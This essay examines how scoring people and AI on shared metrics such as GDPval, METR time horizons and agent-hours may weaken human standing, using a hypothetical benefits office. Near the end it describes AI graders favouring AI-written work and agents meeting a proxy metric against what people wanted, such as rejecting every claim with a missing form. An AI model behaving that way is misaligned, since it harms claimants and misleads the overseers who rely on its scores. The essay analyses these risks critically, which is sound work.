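# Scoring people and AI on the same metrics: how it could weaken human standing in AI-run institutions

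## Commensuration, standing and AI-run institutions

Commensuration means comparing different things by expressing them in a common metric, as prices, school rankings and cost-benefit ratios do. Employers and AI developers now report the work of people and AI systems in the same units, such as win rates, cost per task and hours of work completed. AI may take over much human work however it is measured. The narrower question is whether the shared metrics themselves push institutions towards replacing people, and whether those people then lose their claim on the institution along with their jobs.

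Suppose a benefits office employs thirty caseworkers and also runs AI agents, software that can read a claim, check the records, write to the claimant and reach a decision. The manager tracks them all on one dashboard, which shows cases closed per day. A typical caseworker closes 12 at £20 each, while an AI agent closes 300 at £2 each. The budget falls, and the manager must decide whom to keep. Near the bottom of the list is a caseworker who spent most of Tuesday on the phone with a widower whose claim had stalled because his wife's surname was spelled two ways in her papers. The dashboard shows that day's work as one closed case.

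Every figure on the dashboard is accurate. The important things are how the manager interprets the column and what the office does as a result.

### What commensuration does

In *Commensuration as a Social Process*, Espeland and Stevens (1998) defined commensuration as "the comparison of different entities according to a common metric". They treated it as both a technique and a form of power, and thought sociologists had neglected it even though routine decisions depend on it.

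Commensuration involves more than counting. An office that counts the claims in its in-tray assumes that the claims are much alike. Commensuration starts when someone takes two things that people had regarded as unlike, picks a property they share, and ranks them by how much of it each has. The office could have kept caseworkers' output and software performance in separate reports for years. Putting both figures in the same column produces a ratio, 25 to 1, which can prompt a decision that neither report would have prompted.

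The ratio also makes a difference in kind look like a difference in degree. The foreword *What Numbers Do* argues that numbers generally have this effect, and that they produce a hierarchy in which more is usually better. The caseworker and the software did different sorts of work before the dashboard, but the dashboard presents them as doing the same work, with the caseworker doing it more slowly.

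A common score leaves out a good deal of context. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder spent years studying how American law schools responded to a magazine's rankings. *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021) looks back on that work. The magazine applied one formula to every school, including those with a distinct mission such as public service. Deans could talk at length about what was special about their own schools, and they were frustrated that outsiders focused on a single number. Scores are meant to leave out some context, since nobody can run an office by reading full accounts of thirty people's weeks. A common score can also expose favouritism that a richer, vaguer judgement would hide. But whatever the formula leaves out can inform a decision only if it arrives some other way.

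Shared metrics also create ties between people who have never met, such as two pupils who sat the same standardised test. *What Numbers Do* calls this kind of tie "abstract but sometimes fateful". Espeland describes rankings as placing everyone in a precise relationship with everyone else, so that a law school can do well and still drop because a competitor adopted a practice the school finds distasteful. The caseworker now has a similar tie to a software product whose engineers have never seen the office. When the vendor ships a faster version, the caseworker falls further behind without having done anything differently.

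Espeland argues that, in retrospect, the earlier research on rankings underplayed how far numbers help to create the thing they measure. This can happen in the benefits office, for example. Before the dashboard, a case might have had no clear end, because the widower's claim overlapped with his housing problem, which overlapped with his debts. To count closed cases, somebody had to define what closing a case meant. AI agents are good at the task this definition created, which may not be quite the one caseworkers used to do.

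### Friendship, money and the refusal to compare

Philosophers use the term incommensurability when discussing comparisons that strike people as wrong in principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses the term in a strict sense: two things are incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The standard example, from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, is a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, where neither seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. It doesn't seem to be, so the argument is that the original two were not equally good. Critics reply that such cases show only ignorance about which option is better, or vagueness in the word "better".

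Raz's other example, friendship and money, bears more directly on institutions. Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, illustrates it with an eccentric billionaire who offers a million dollars to anyone willing to end a close friendship. A real friend refuses and resents the offer. Raz concludes that friends believe friendship and money cannot be compared, and that holding this belief is part of being capable of friendship. Believing that the friendship was worth less than the money, or the same, would not explain the reaction. If friends believed it was worth more, they ought to be glad to buy a friendship, and most would be a bargain at $99.99. On this account, someone who does weigh friends against money makes no mistake in doing so but is incapable of friendship.

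Chang thinks this argument proves too much. Judging a friendship to be worth more than one dollar surely does not disqualify anyone from friendship. And if someone who has never considered whether the two are comparable gives the wrong answer, that does not make all their past friendships a sham. Chang suggests that such goods are emphatically comparable. These objections look strong against the claim that friends must believe in incomparability.

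They do not undermine one of Raz's observations, which does not depend on the theory. People respond differently to direct and indirect exchanges of the same two goods. Many people move away from their friends for a better-paid job, and no one is indignant, but the same people would refuse cash for a promise to stop seeing a friend. Many workers accept higher wages for a job that exposes them to carcinogens, though they would turn down a lump sum for the exposure alone. The benefits office has always traded staff against money indirectly, through budget rounds and unfilled vacancies. Its dashboard makes the trade more direct by comparing a named caseworker at £20 a case with software at £2. If Raz is right that direct exchange carries a symbolic meaning of its own, the manager sends the caseworker a message by making the comparison, even if the caseworker keeps the job.

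The caseworker and the AI agent can still be compared in some respects. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, comparisons are made with respect to some consideration, and the two are plainly comparable on cases closed per day. Any serious claim of incommensurability concerns their overall worth to the office. People can easily mistake a comparison of cases closed for a comparison of overall worth when only the first comes with a figure.

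The legal study *Comparison-Excluding Commitments* distinguishes two obstacles to comparing things on a common scale. Sometimes people have no suitable metric, which the study treats as a fairly minor problem because courts can construct one. At other times a scale exists, but people hold a commitment that rules out using it for the comparison. Defenders of human work often rely on the first obstacle, arguing that nobody can measure what a good caseworker does. That defence weakens whenever somebody builds a plausible measure, as OpenAI did for a range of professional tasks with its GDPval benchmark. If the office were instead committed to giving anyone who loses an income a hearing before another human being, that commitment would still hold even if the software scored well. But it would need its own justification, and the study recommends that courts acknowledge such commitments only where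 that justification is procedural.

### Standing

Standing is a person's position in an institution as someone it needs, must listen to, and must treat as more than a cost. These three parts have different sources, and people can lose one without losing the others.

Whether an institution needs someone is a matter of fact. The office needs its caseworkers if claims would go unpaid without them, and it stops needing them when something else will do the job at a tolerable price. Treating someone as more than a cost is a moral requirement. Its classic statement is in Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, which holds that something else of equivalent value can replace whatever has a price, while whatever has dignity is above all price and has no equivalent. On this view, human beings have dignity, and nobody may use them merely as a means.

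Kant does not supply an argument against all scoring of human work. The same passage assigns skill and diligence in work a market price. It places the person's humanity beyond price, but not the caseworker's 12 cases a day. Bader argues in *The dignity of humanity* that humanity is better understood as a status than as a kind of value. If dignity is a status, rather than a value that can be larger or smaller, no score adds to it or subtracts from it. The office may then compare outputs, so long as it does not treat the comparison as settling what it owes the people who produced them. Whether real offices keep those two matters apart is an empirical question that Kant's distinction cannot answer.

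For the remaining part, being heard, the most useful source is the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who understands equality as a feature of relationships rather than of wealth. emptywheel's *Freedom and Equality* (2019), a series of blog posts on Anderson's work, explains that relational equality is defined by its opposite, social hierarchy. It reports that Anderson distinguishes hierarchies of command, standing and esteem, which concern, roughly, who gives the orders, whose interests count and who receives honour. (Anderson's "standing" is narrower than the sense defined above.) Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the relational ideal as a community whose members relate and stand as equals, without exploitation or marginalisation, and contrasts it with theories concerned only with how much each person gets. For example, a generous redundancy payment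 might fully meet a complaint about distribution without addressing a caseworker's complaint that nobody consulted them.

A person can have one part of standing without the others. A hospital cannot open without its night cleaners, yet it may never ask them anything. A specialist contractor can be indispensable and closely consulted and still be, to the firm, only an expense that ends with the contract. An employee on long-term sick leave may contribute nothing this year and attend no meetings, while the employer keeps paying a salary out of loyalty or legal duty. A caseworker whose files have all gone to AI agents might still sit on the staff council and have a right to be consulted. So evidence that AI has made a group less needed is not by itself evidence that the group has lost its voice, or that its employer now regards it purely as an expense. Anyone who claims that the first loss causes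 the others has to explain how.

### AI-run institutions and the people they serve

An AI-run institution is an organisation in which AI systems do most of the work and make or shape most routine decisions. This is a matter of degree, and AI's share of the work can differ from its share of the decisions. In one version of the benefits office, AI agents prepare every file but a caseworker decides each refusal. In another, human staff make all the home visits and telephone calls, but software decides which claimants get one. Humans do more of the work in the second office, but they make fewer of the decisions. An institution might go most of the way from using AI to being run by it without anyone having chosen that.

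The patients, pupils, claimants or customers of such an institution have interests that may conflict with those of its staff. A claimant who has waited nine weeks for rent money could reasonably prefer an AI agent that pays on Thursday over a sympathetic caseworker who pays next month. Common metrics can even strengthen the people an institution serves. Espeland told Ossandón that law-school rankings had caused a "weird reversal of power": applicants, in some ways the least powerful people involved, now made choices that fed back into the rankings, and deans had to take more notice of them. Staff also have an obvious motive to exaggerate the value of their contributions that the score leaves out.

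The conflict is only partial. The caseworker who untangled the widower's papers was also the person in the office who listened to him, so he loses something too if nobody takes over that role. He needs the office to be answerable, which means giving reasons to the people it affects, hearing their objections and putting its wrongs right. Human staff do not guarantee this, and a largely automated office with a working appeals process might do better than an unhelpful one staffed entirely by people. Losses to employees and losses to the people served therefore need separate evidence.

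### The proposed chain and its rival

With these terms in place, the argument that shared metrics weaken human standing has six steps.

1. Someone devises a score that both human and AI work can receive.
2. Managers use that score to choose between a person and a machine for a particular job.
3. The institution turns such choices into a rule, for example that no team may hire until it has shown that AI cannot do the work.
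4. People and managers reshape the work to suit the score, which makes the remaining human work easier to compare and to replace.
5. As the institution needs its people less, they lose their voice in it, and it comes to treat them as a cost.
6. With fewer people inside who can object or make exceptions, the institution becomes less answerable to those it serves.

The last two steps overlap with gradual disempowerment, a broader hypothesis that humanity loses influence bit by bit as AI replaces people throughout society. The distinctive claim here is that measurement helps cause this loss.

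A sceptic can accept that all six things happen but deny that the score does much to cause them. On this view, AI displaces people because it is cheaper or better, whatever anyone measures. Even without a dashboard, the benefits office would have seen from its accounts that its software cost a tenth as much per case. Employers were comparing the costs of labour and machinery long before anyone computed a win rate. The sceptic would therefore expect removing the dashboard to delay the same caseworkers' departure by only a year.

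For a good deal of work, the rival view is probably right. Where AI costs less and does as well by every standard that anyone involved would accept, the choice of score hardly matters. But the benefits office could judge performance by several standards: claims closed, claims paid correctly, decisions that survive an appeal, or claimants still housed six months later. An office that tracks only claims closed may replace people it would have kept if it had tracked whether claimants stayed housed. The two views therefore make different predictions about two offices that have the same software at the same price but different scoring systems. If the choice of score affects staffing, the offices should end up with different numbers of staff, and the gap should be widest in work whose value the score misses. If the rival view is correct, their staffing should converge.

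The dispute over jobs does not settle the later steps. Caseworkers could lose their jobs solely because AI is cheaper and still keep their seats on the staff council, or the claimants they used to serve could keep a real right of appeal. An office could also stop listening to its staff without replacing any of them.

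## How human and AI work are put on one scale

James Watt's firm usually charged for a steam engine by taking a third of what the customer saved on coal by replacing an older engine. Breweries and mills that ran on horses had no older engine, so in the early 1780s Watt calculated how much work a horse could do. A horse walking a circle of 12-foot radius turned a mill wheel 144 times an hour, and Watt judged that it pulled with 180 pounds of force, which comes to about 32,600 foot-pounds of work a minute. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton settled on 33,000 and called it one horsepower.

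Watt had a good deal of choice in setting the value of one horsepower. John Smeaton had estimated a horse's output at about 22,900 foot-pounds a minute and John Desaguliers at 44,000, so an engine that could replace ten horses by Desaguliers' estimate could replace nineteen by Smeaton's. A horse can also produce almost fifteen horsepower for a few seconds, but Watt's unit describes steady pulling, which suited buyers who wanted a wheel turned all day.

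It is harder to show that the unit did much to replace the horse. Eighty years earlier, Thomas Savery had compared engines with horses without any fixed unit, writing that an engine could do the work of two horses pulling together, for which an owner had to keep ten or twelve. A brewer who knew an engine's horsepower still had to compare the price of coal with the price of feed. Horses went on pulling carts through city streets for more than a century after Watt, until motor vehicles could do that work. Horsepower gave buyers and sellers a number to put in a contract and helped brewers choose what size of engine to order. That probably sped up some sales, but on the whole the history fits the sceptic's view that machines take over work when they are cheaper or better.

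Watt's comparison was also easier to make, because a raised weight is the same result whether a horse or an engine raised it. Most office work has no unit like the foot-pound. AI developers and researchers have instead used finished documents, hours of human time and hours of software runtime, and which work counts as equal depends on the measure they choose.

### GDPval

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses finished documents. It draws on the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, it covers the mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total earnings. These 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

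They then recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the deliverable the expert produced, such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or report. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published scores come from a subset of 220. The experts reported that the tasks in this subset took them an average of 404 minutes each.

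An AI model receives the same request and files as a human professional and produces its own deliverable. Another professional from the same occupation then ranks the two unlabeled versions. Each comparison takes over an hour on average and ends in a win, a tie or a loss for the model. The researchers ran each model three times on each task and had three people grade every attempt.

GDPval treats two pieces of work as equal when an experienced outside grader compares them and prefers neither. The grader does not have to decide whether either piece was good enough to use, and nobody finds out what happened to the client afterwards.

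The headline figures depend on how ties are counted. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmarks, notes that the public leaderboard shows both a win rate and a combined rate for wins and ties. A model that wins 40 of 100 comparisons, ties 10 and loses 50 scores 50% on the combined rate, even though graders preferred the human's work more often.

Scores have risen quickly on either measure. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, a win rate of 12.5%. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in their 2025 paper, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons, and in December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) pointed out in late October that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, instead cites results on computer use, including 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. There is little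 reason to think that Astra would do worse than GPT-5.2 on GDPval, and the year-old score of 70.9% probably understates what current models can do.

Patwardhan and colleagues planned for models becoming too capable for the comparison with humans to be useful. They write that because a win rate is relative, OpenAI could replace the human baseline with a stronger model's output and keep evaluating. The same metric would then no longer compare models with people.

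The score partly reflects presentation. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on every type of file except plain text, where GPT-5 led. Graders praised Claude's formatting and slide layouts, and GPT-5's accuracy. Black squares spoiled more than half of GPT-5's PDFs. When the researchers told it to turn its documents into images and check them before submitting, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points. The graders had reason to penalise the squares, since a professional might well reject a report full of them. But a model can gain five points on this scale from a better prompt about page layout, with no change in its accounting or nursing ability.

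GDPval also leaves out much of the work that surrounds a document in an actual job, including physical work and tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, use personal information or a firm's own software, or involve communication between people. In the benefits office, the phone call about the widower's misspelled surname would be excluded on at least two of these grounds, but the letter that followed could be a GDPval task.

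Each request also comes with the full context, and the model has one attempt, without a client to question or a colleague to object. Patwardhan and colleagues tested part of this simplification by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length, so that GPT-5 had to work out where to find the data and how to approach the problem. It did worse, and had particular trouble working out the context. They did not test responsibility, and a benchmark of this type could hardly do so. The human expert once had to take responsibility for the work, answer questions about it and fix it if it was wrong, but the grader sees only the file.

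Losses also all count the same, though an employer would care a great deal about how bad each one was. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29% of the losses as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% as catastrophic, a category that includes insulting a customer or giving the wrong diagnosis.

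### Whole projects and human hours

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) also compares deliverables, but it uses whole freelance projects. AI agents received the briefs and files for jobs that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video and game design. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

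That result came in October 2025, within weeks of Claude Opus 4.1 scoring 47.6% on GDPval. Both tests count AI and human work as equal when someone would be as happy to receive one as the other. GDPval's tasks are tightly specified requests for a document, whereas the other test uses projects such as a freelance animation or a set of building plans, where many parts must fit together and one broken file can ruin the project.

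METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task in a set. They then fit a logistic curve, which predicts an AI agent's chance of success from that human time. If p is the chance of success and t is the human time, the curve has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b ln t

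where a reflects how capable the agent is and b how sharply its success falls off on longer tasks. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which the right-hand side is zero. An 80% horizon is always shorter, by a factor of 4^(1/b). With an invented b of 0.6 that factor is about ten, so an agent with a ten-hour horizon at even odds has only a one-hour horizon at 80%. Neither figure describes how long the agent runs. It may finish a ten-hour task in minutes.

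This method treats any two tasks as equally hard if they take a person equally long. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly changed across tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, then rose steadily for longer tasks. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold gains.

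The human completion times are also uncertain, particularly for long tasks. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Two months later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the specific number literally.

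METR's original analysis also took each human time from successful attempts only. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were consistently off by as much as one tester typically differs from another, the horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3. The rate of growth barely changed in any of these cases. METR's trend is therefore far more reliable than any single horizon, but a manager who needs to know what a system can do now has to rely on a single horizon.

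OpenAI groups the research tasks its employees give to coding agents by how long each task would take a person. In November 2026, it estimated how often the agents finish these tasks without human intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

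These are real tasks that somebody wanted done, which is a considerable advantage over a benchmark. But the researchers choose what to delegate, and OpenAI cautioned that their choices may have changed over the period. If researchers stopped delegating jobs that agents were likely to fail, success rates would rise even if the agents stayed the same. Success rates also varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved watching training runs for problems and at 25% of jobs that involved writing code to serve models to users. The 46% figure is therefore often a very poor estimate of the chance that an agent can do a particular person's job.

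### Agent-hours

OpenAI also counts the hours its agents run. Its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), added up all agent runtime in the research division and divided it into eight-hour days. By mid-August the division was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. In October the figure averaged 5.7 per researcher each day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

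The unit measures agent runtime, though it sounds like a count of assistants, three per researcher at first and later nearly six. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the first figure means 24.8 hours of combined runtime for every eight hours of human work, including the runtime of agents that other agents started. An hour in which an agent makes no progress counts as much as an hour in which it fixes a bug. A model that did the same job in half the time would halve the count.

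GDPval shows how much human hours and agent hours can differ for the same work. On Patwardhan and colleagues' averages, GPT-5 produced its deliverables about 90 times faster than the experts, so a document that represents 6.7 hours of human work took the model about four and a half minutes. An employer who counted agent hours as staff hours would credit the model with almost nothing for that document, but would credit a slower agent that took all day to produce the same document with a full day's work.

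OpenAI asked its researchers to weigh people against AI more directly. In a survey of 101 people that posed a hypothetical trade, the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount for three months' access to frontier agents, The Rundown AI reported. The result gives some indication of how useful these researchers find the agents. But the question also involved trading colleagues for software, the kind of trade Raz thought people resist when friendship is at stake. Respondents evidently answered without much difficulty, though they didn't have to name the colleagues they would give up.

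### Why current results disagree

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared OpenAI's internal results with METR-style time horizons. Using a general index of AI capability, Naam estimated that the best models at the start of September should have had a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. That is 133 times the central estimate from OpenAI's own data, about 12 minutes. When Naam compared the same models in both sets of figures, the ratio fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

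Part of the gap arises because Naam extrapolated the longer horizons from an index and METR did not measure them. The 80% threshold also widens the gap, because ordinary work includes some tasks that nobody could complete as written. If these make up more than a fifth of a batch, no agent can reach 80% on it. Naam acknowledges that some readers raised impossible tasks as an objection.

Naam's explanation is that a benchmark needs tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, which selects for tidy work. METR's researchers share some of this concern. Their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. One task required models to design new AI evaluations, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff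 judged none of the designs useful, although the same generation of models kept improving quickly at coding.

The tests also get their human times in different ways. METR's come largely from testers or estimates, while OpenAI estimates how long its tasks would take a person in the research division. Someone who has worked on a codebase for two years might need twenty minutes for a fix that would take an outsider an afternoon. An agent that can make the fix would get credit for an afternoon on one scale and twenty minutes on the other.

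A newer benchmark shows how much scores depend on which work is tested. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that a benchmark meant to track the best models should not sample occupations by their share of GDP, as GDPval does. They test fields where they expect the most AI revenue, such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and the best model they tested scores 12%. They deliberately leave out government, real estate and insurance. GDPval includes government, which was among the sectors where the strongest models of 2025 already came close to matching experts.

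The measures that have published repeated results all show AI improving quickly, and a best score of 12% across GDPx's specialist fields is compatible with a 70% score on office documents. The levels differ because "an hour of human work" and "as good as a professional" refer to different things in each measure. A benefits office could learn from the published figures mainly that agents will be able to do more of its caseworkers' tasks next year. To find out how many they can do now, it would have to measure its own tasks.

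### What a success rate is worth in money

Success rates affect staffing largely through cost. The simplest comparison divides what a person costs by what an AI run costs, and it produces spectacular ratios. On GDPval's tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues put the human cost at $361 on average, and GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper. But an employer that wants usable work has to check it and redo the failures. Suppose that AI tries first, a person reviews the result, and a person does the task from scratch if the result is not good enough. The expected cost of a task is then

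c_A + r + (1 − p)c_H

where c_A is the cost of the AI run, r the cost of review, p the AI's success rate and c_H the cost of having a person do the whole task.

In an invented example, the person costs $400 (c_H), the AI run $5 (c_A) and the review $80 (r). If the AI's success rate p is 0.7, the total expected cost of trying AI first is 5 + 80 + 0.3 × 400, or $205, roughly half the cost of using a person from the start. If p is 0.2, the total is 5 + 80 + 0.8 × 400, or $405, which is $5 more than using a person from the start. The two routes cost the same when p equals (c_A + r)/c_H, or about 21%. Making the AI run free would lower that threshold only to 20%, because the review accounts for $80 of the $85 spent on each AI attempt.

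The actual averages for GDPval behave in the same way. A review took an expert 109 minutes and cost $86.

| Model | Win rate | Human cost divided by cost of AI run | Human cost divided by cost with one review and human redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 |

GPT-4o had by far the largest cost advantage before review, but with review included, using it would have cost more than not using it. Review also reduced GPT-5's 474-fold cost advantage to a saving of about 15%. GPT-5.2's success rate was 70.9%, counting ties as successes. At that rate, and with the review cost unchanged, the formula gives about $191 a task, compared with $361 without AI. Higher success rates therefore matter much more to an employer at this stage than cheaper computing.

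An employer can also let the AI retry after a failure. If each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, the expected cost of repeating until one works is (c_A + r)/p, since each failed attempt still needs a review. With the invented figures, that is about $121 at a success rate of 0.7 and $425 at a rate of 0.2. In practice, later attempts may go better because the reviewer can adjust the prompt, or worse because the model keeps making the same mistake.

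The formula assumes that people's work needs no checking and never fails, which is unfair to AI. It also assumes that the reviewer catches every bad result, and this is unfair to people. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which can be very high in some fields.

The benefits office's dashboard showed a cost per case of £20 for staff and £2 for the agent, leaving out the cost of review. If checking each of the agent's decisions cost £5, and staff had to redo the 30% of cases it got wrong, the agent's true cost per case would be 2 + 5 + 0.3 × 20, or £13. The saving would still be substantial, but it would be 35% rather than 90%.

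A manager under pressure could get back to £2 by dropping the review. The office would then pay for mistakes in other ways, such as appeals and back payments, or claimants would bear the loss. In the $400 example, if an uncaught mistake costs the employer L, reviewing is worthwhile only if L is greater than c_H + r/(1 − p). That threshold is about $667 at a success rate of 0.7 and $2,000 at 0.95, so as AI gets better, a mistake has to cost the employer more to justify a review. Where most of the loss falls on a claimant, L may never get that high.

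### Who grades the work

The success rate in the formula depends on human judgement. For GDPval, professionals graded the work, and two graders gave the same verdict only 71% of the time. Graders weren't told which files came from a machine, but one who had used these systems could have guessed, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

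Expert graders are slow and expensive, so Patwardhan and colleagues trained an AI model to imitate them. The model agreed with the experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommended human grading and did not consider the model a full substitute.

An agreement rate cannot show whether a grader is biased. Suppose an AI grader agrees with the experts on 66 of 100 comparisons, with no ties. If the 34 disagreements are split evenly between favouring the human's work and favouring the model's, the model's win rate is the same as under the experts' grading, but if they all favour the model, its win rate is 34 points higher.

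AI graders may favour work by AI. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) studied language models that judged summaries. The models could often tell their own summaries from those of people and other models, and they tended to score their own higher. As training made models better at recognising their own writing, their preference for it grew.

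In *AI–AI bias* (*PNAS*, 2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues tested whether language models prefer AI writing in general. They borrowed their design from studies of job discrimination, in which employers receive matched applications that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name. A language model had to choose between two consumer products, two academic papers or two films, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models consistently favoured the items that a language model had described.

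Laurito and colleagues gave similar choices to a small group of people to check whether the AI descriptions were simply better. Overall, these people preferred the AI descriptions less strongly than the models did. Better writing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but the group was too small to show how much of it is bias. The models tested, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are also far behind those in use now. Newer models could be less biased, or better at recognising AI-written text.

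AI already does some of the scoring in these measures. OpenAI's September task success figures came from an AI classifier that judged whether each agent had done what the researcher wanted. Anthropic's index of how much of its research Claude leads relies partly on Claude's own ratings, according to The Rundown AI. These AI raters do not choose between a person's work and a machine's, so the experiments do not apply to them directly. Similar leniency toward AI work would still inflate the success rates.

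The bias would do most harm where people and AI are compared directly. Suppose the benefits office has an AI model grade every decision letter for clarity, and the model scores AI-written prose slightly higher. Caseworkers' scores would be lower even when claimants understood their letters just as well, and the dashboard would present the gap as a difference in quality. Removing names from the letters would not help, because the writing style would still affect the scores.

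The office would still have a strong incentive to use such a grader. In the $400 example, review costs $80 and the AI run costs $5, so replacing the human reviewer saves far more than any discount on the AI run could. Replacing the reviewer also removes the person whose judgement could have shown that the scores were inaccurate.

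## How a shared score shifts the choice between a person and a machine

Even an accurate score can lead a manager to choose wrongly between a person and a machine if they differ in the work it leaves out. Suppose each worker, human or AI, produces measured value m and unmeasured value u, and costs the institution c, all in money over the same period. Unmeasured value includes value to the people served. A manager who goes by the score compares workers on m − c, but counting everything would mean comparing them on m + u − c.

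| Worker | m | u | c | Score-led value (m − c) | Full value (m + u − c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | 100 | 30 | 60 | 40 | 70 |
| AI agent | 90 | 5 | 30 | 60 | 65 |
| Same AI agent, cheaper | 90 | 5 | 10 | 80 | 85 |

When the AI costs 30, it leads by 20 on the score. But the caseworker provides 25 more in unmeasured value, so the caseworker is worth 5 more overall. When the AI costs 10, it leads by 40 on the score and by 15 overall. The score still leaves out that 25, but the manager would now choose the AI even if it were included.

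In general, the score wrongly picks the AI when

0 < (m_A − c_A) − (m_H − c_H) < u_H − u_A

where A stands for the AI and H for the human. In the example, this holds while the AI costs between 25 and 50. If its price fell steadily from 60, an office that went by the score would replace the caseworker at 50, and an office that counted everything would wait until 25. If the price halved every year, the score would bring the caseworker's departure forward by exactly one year, which is about what the sceptic expects.

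The sceptic's reply is weaker where people have a large lead on unmeasured value. If the caseworker's u were 90, the full value would be 130. The AI would be worth only 95 even if it were free, so an office that counted everything would keep the caseworker until the AI itself improved. An office that went by the score would still replace the caseworker at 50.

Comparing two workers by m − c gives the same answer as assuming that they have equal unmeasured value, so a manager can do it without believing that this value is zero. The assumption is often reasonable for two caseworkers, who both answer the phone and notice when a claimant sounds desperate, but much less reasonable for a caseworker and a piece of software. A dashboard could therefore compare staff tolerably well for years, then start to mislead managers when the office adds an AI agent to it.

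The error can also favour the person. Suppose the AI agent answers at three in the morning and in the claimant's first language, and the dashboard records neither. Suppose also that the AI has an m of 65, a u of 40 and a cost of 30, while the caseworker has an m of 100, a u of 10 and a cost of 60. The score favours the caseworker by 40 to 35, but with u included the AI is worth 75 and the caseworker 50. The score then protects the caseworker's job at the claimants' expense. An incomplete score therefore favours machines systematically only if people usually have the larger unmeasured value.

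Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give a reason to think they often will. They argue that whether AI takes over a task used to depend on whether the task was routine, and now depends on whether people can measure it. "Any task that can be reduced to a metric can be industrialized," they write. If developers build AI systems to do well on whatever is scored, those systems will tend to be stronger on m than on u.

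They also expect AI agents to produce work that satisfies a measurable proxy but violates what people wanted, which would make u negative. For example, an agent that closes claims by rejecting everyone with a missing form scores well on cases closed but leaves the claimants worse off. If u were −20, even the AI agent that costs 10 would be worth only 60, less than the caseworker's 70.

This argument is theoretical, but it complicates the dispute with the sceptic, who attributes displacement to cost and quality. If Catalini and colleagues are right, AI becomes cheaper and better first at the tasks that somebody has already measured. A metric could then lead to displacement even if no manager consulted it, because it gave developers a target. They also argue that AI extends measurement by turning unstructured events into data. For example, an office could transcribe every phone call and score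 it for helpfulness, which would turn some of the caseworker's u into m. This might protect the caseworker at first but later help to train a replacement.

In the model, u is also fixed for each worker, though it probably depends on who else is there. If the office replaces one caseworker out of thirty, the other 29 can take the widower's call, and claimants lose very little. If it has already replaced 27, replacing another may leave nobody who knows how to sort out his papers. The scores are 40 against 60 every time, so a manager who follows them could be right for the first twenty replacements and wrong for the rest.

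### Paying for work that nobody can measure

Economists studied incomplete measures of work long before anyone compared people with AI agents. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from an argument about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder, but opponents thought teachers would stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing so they could drill whatever was on the test.

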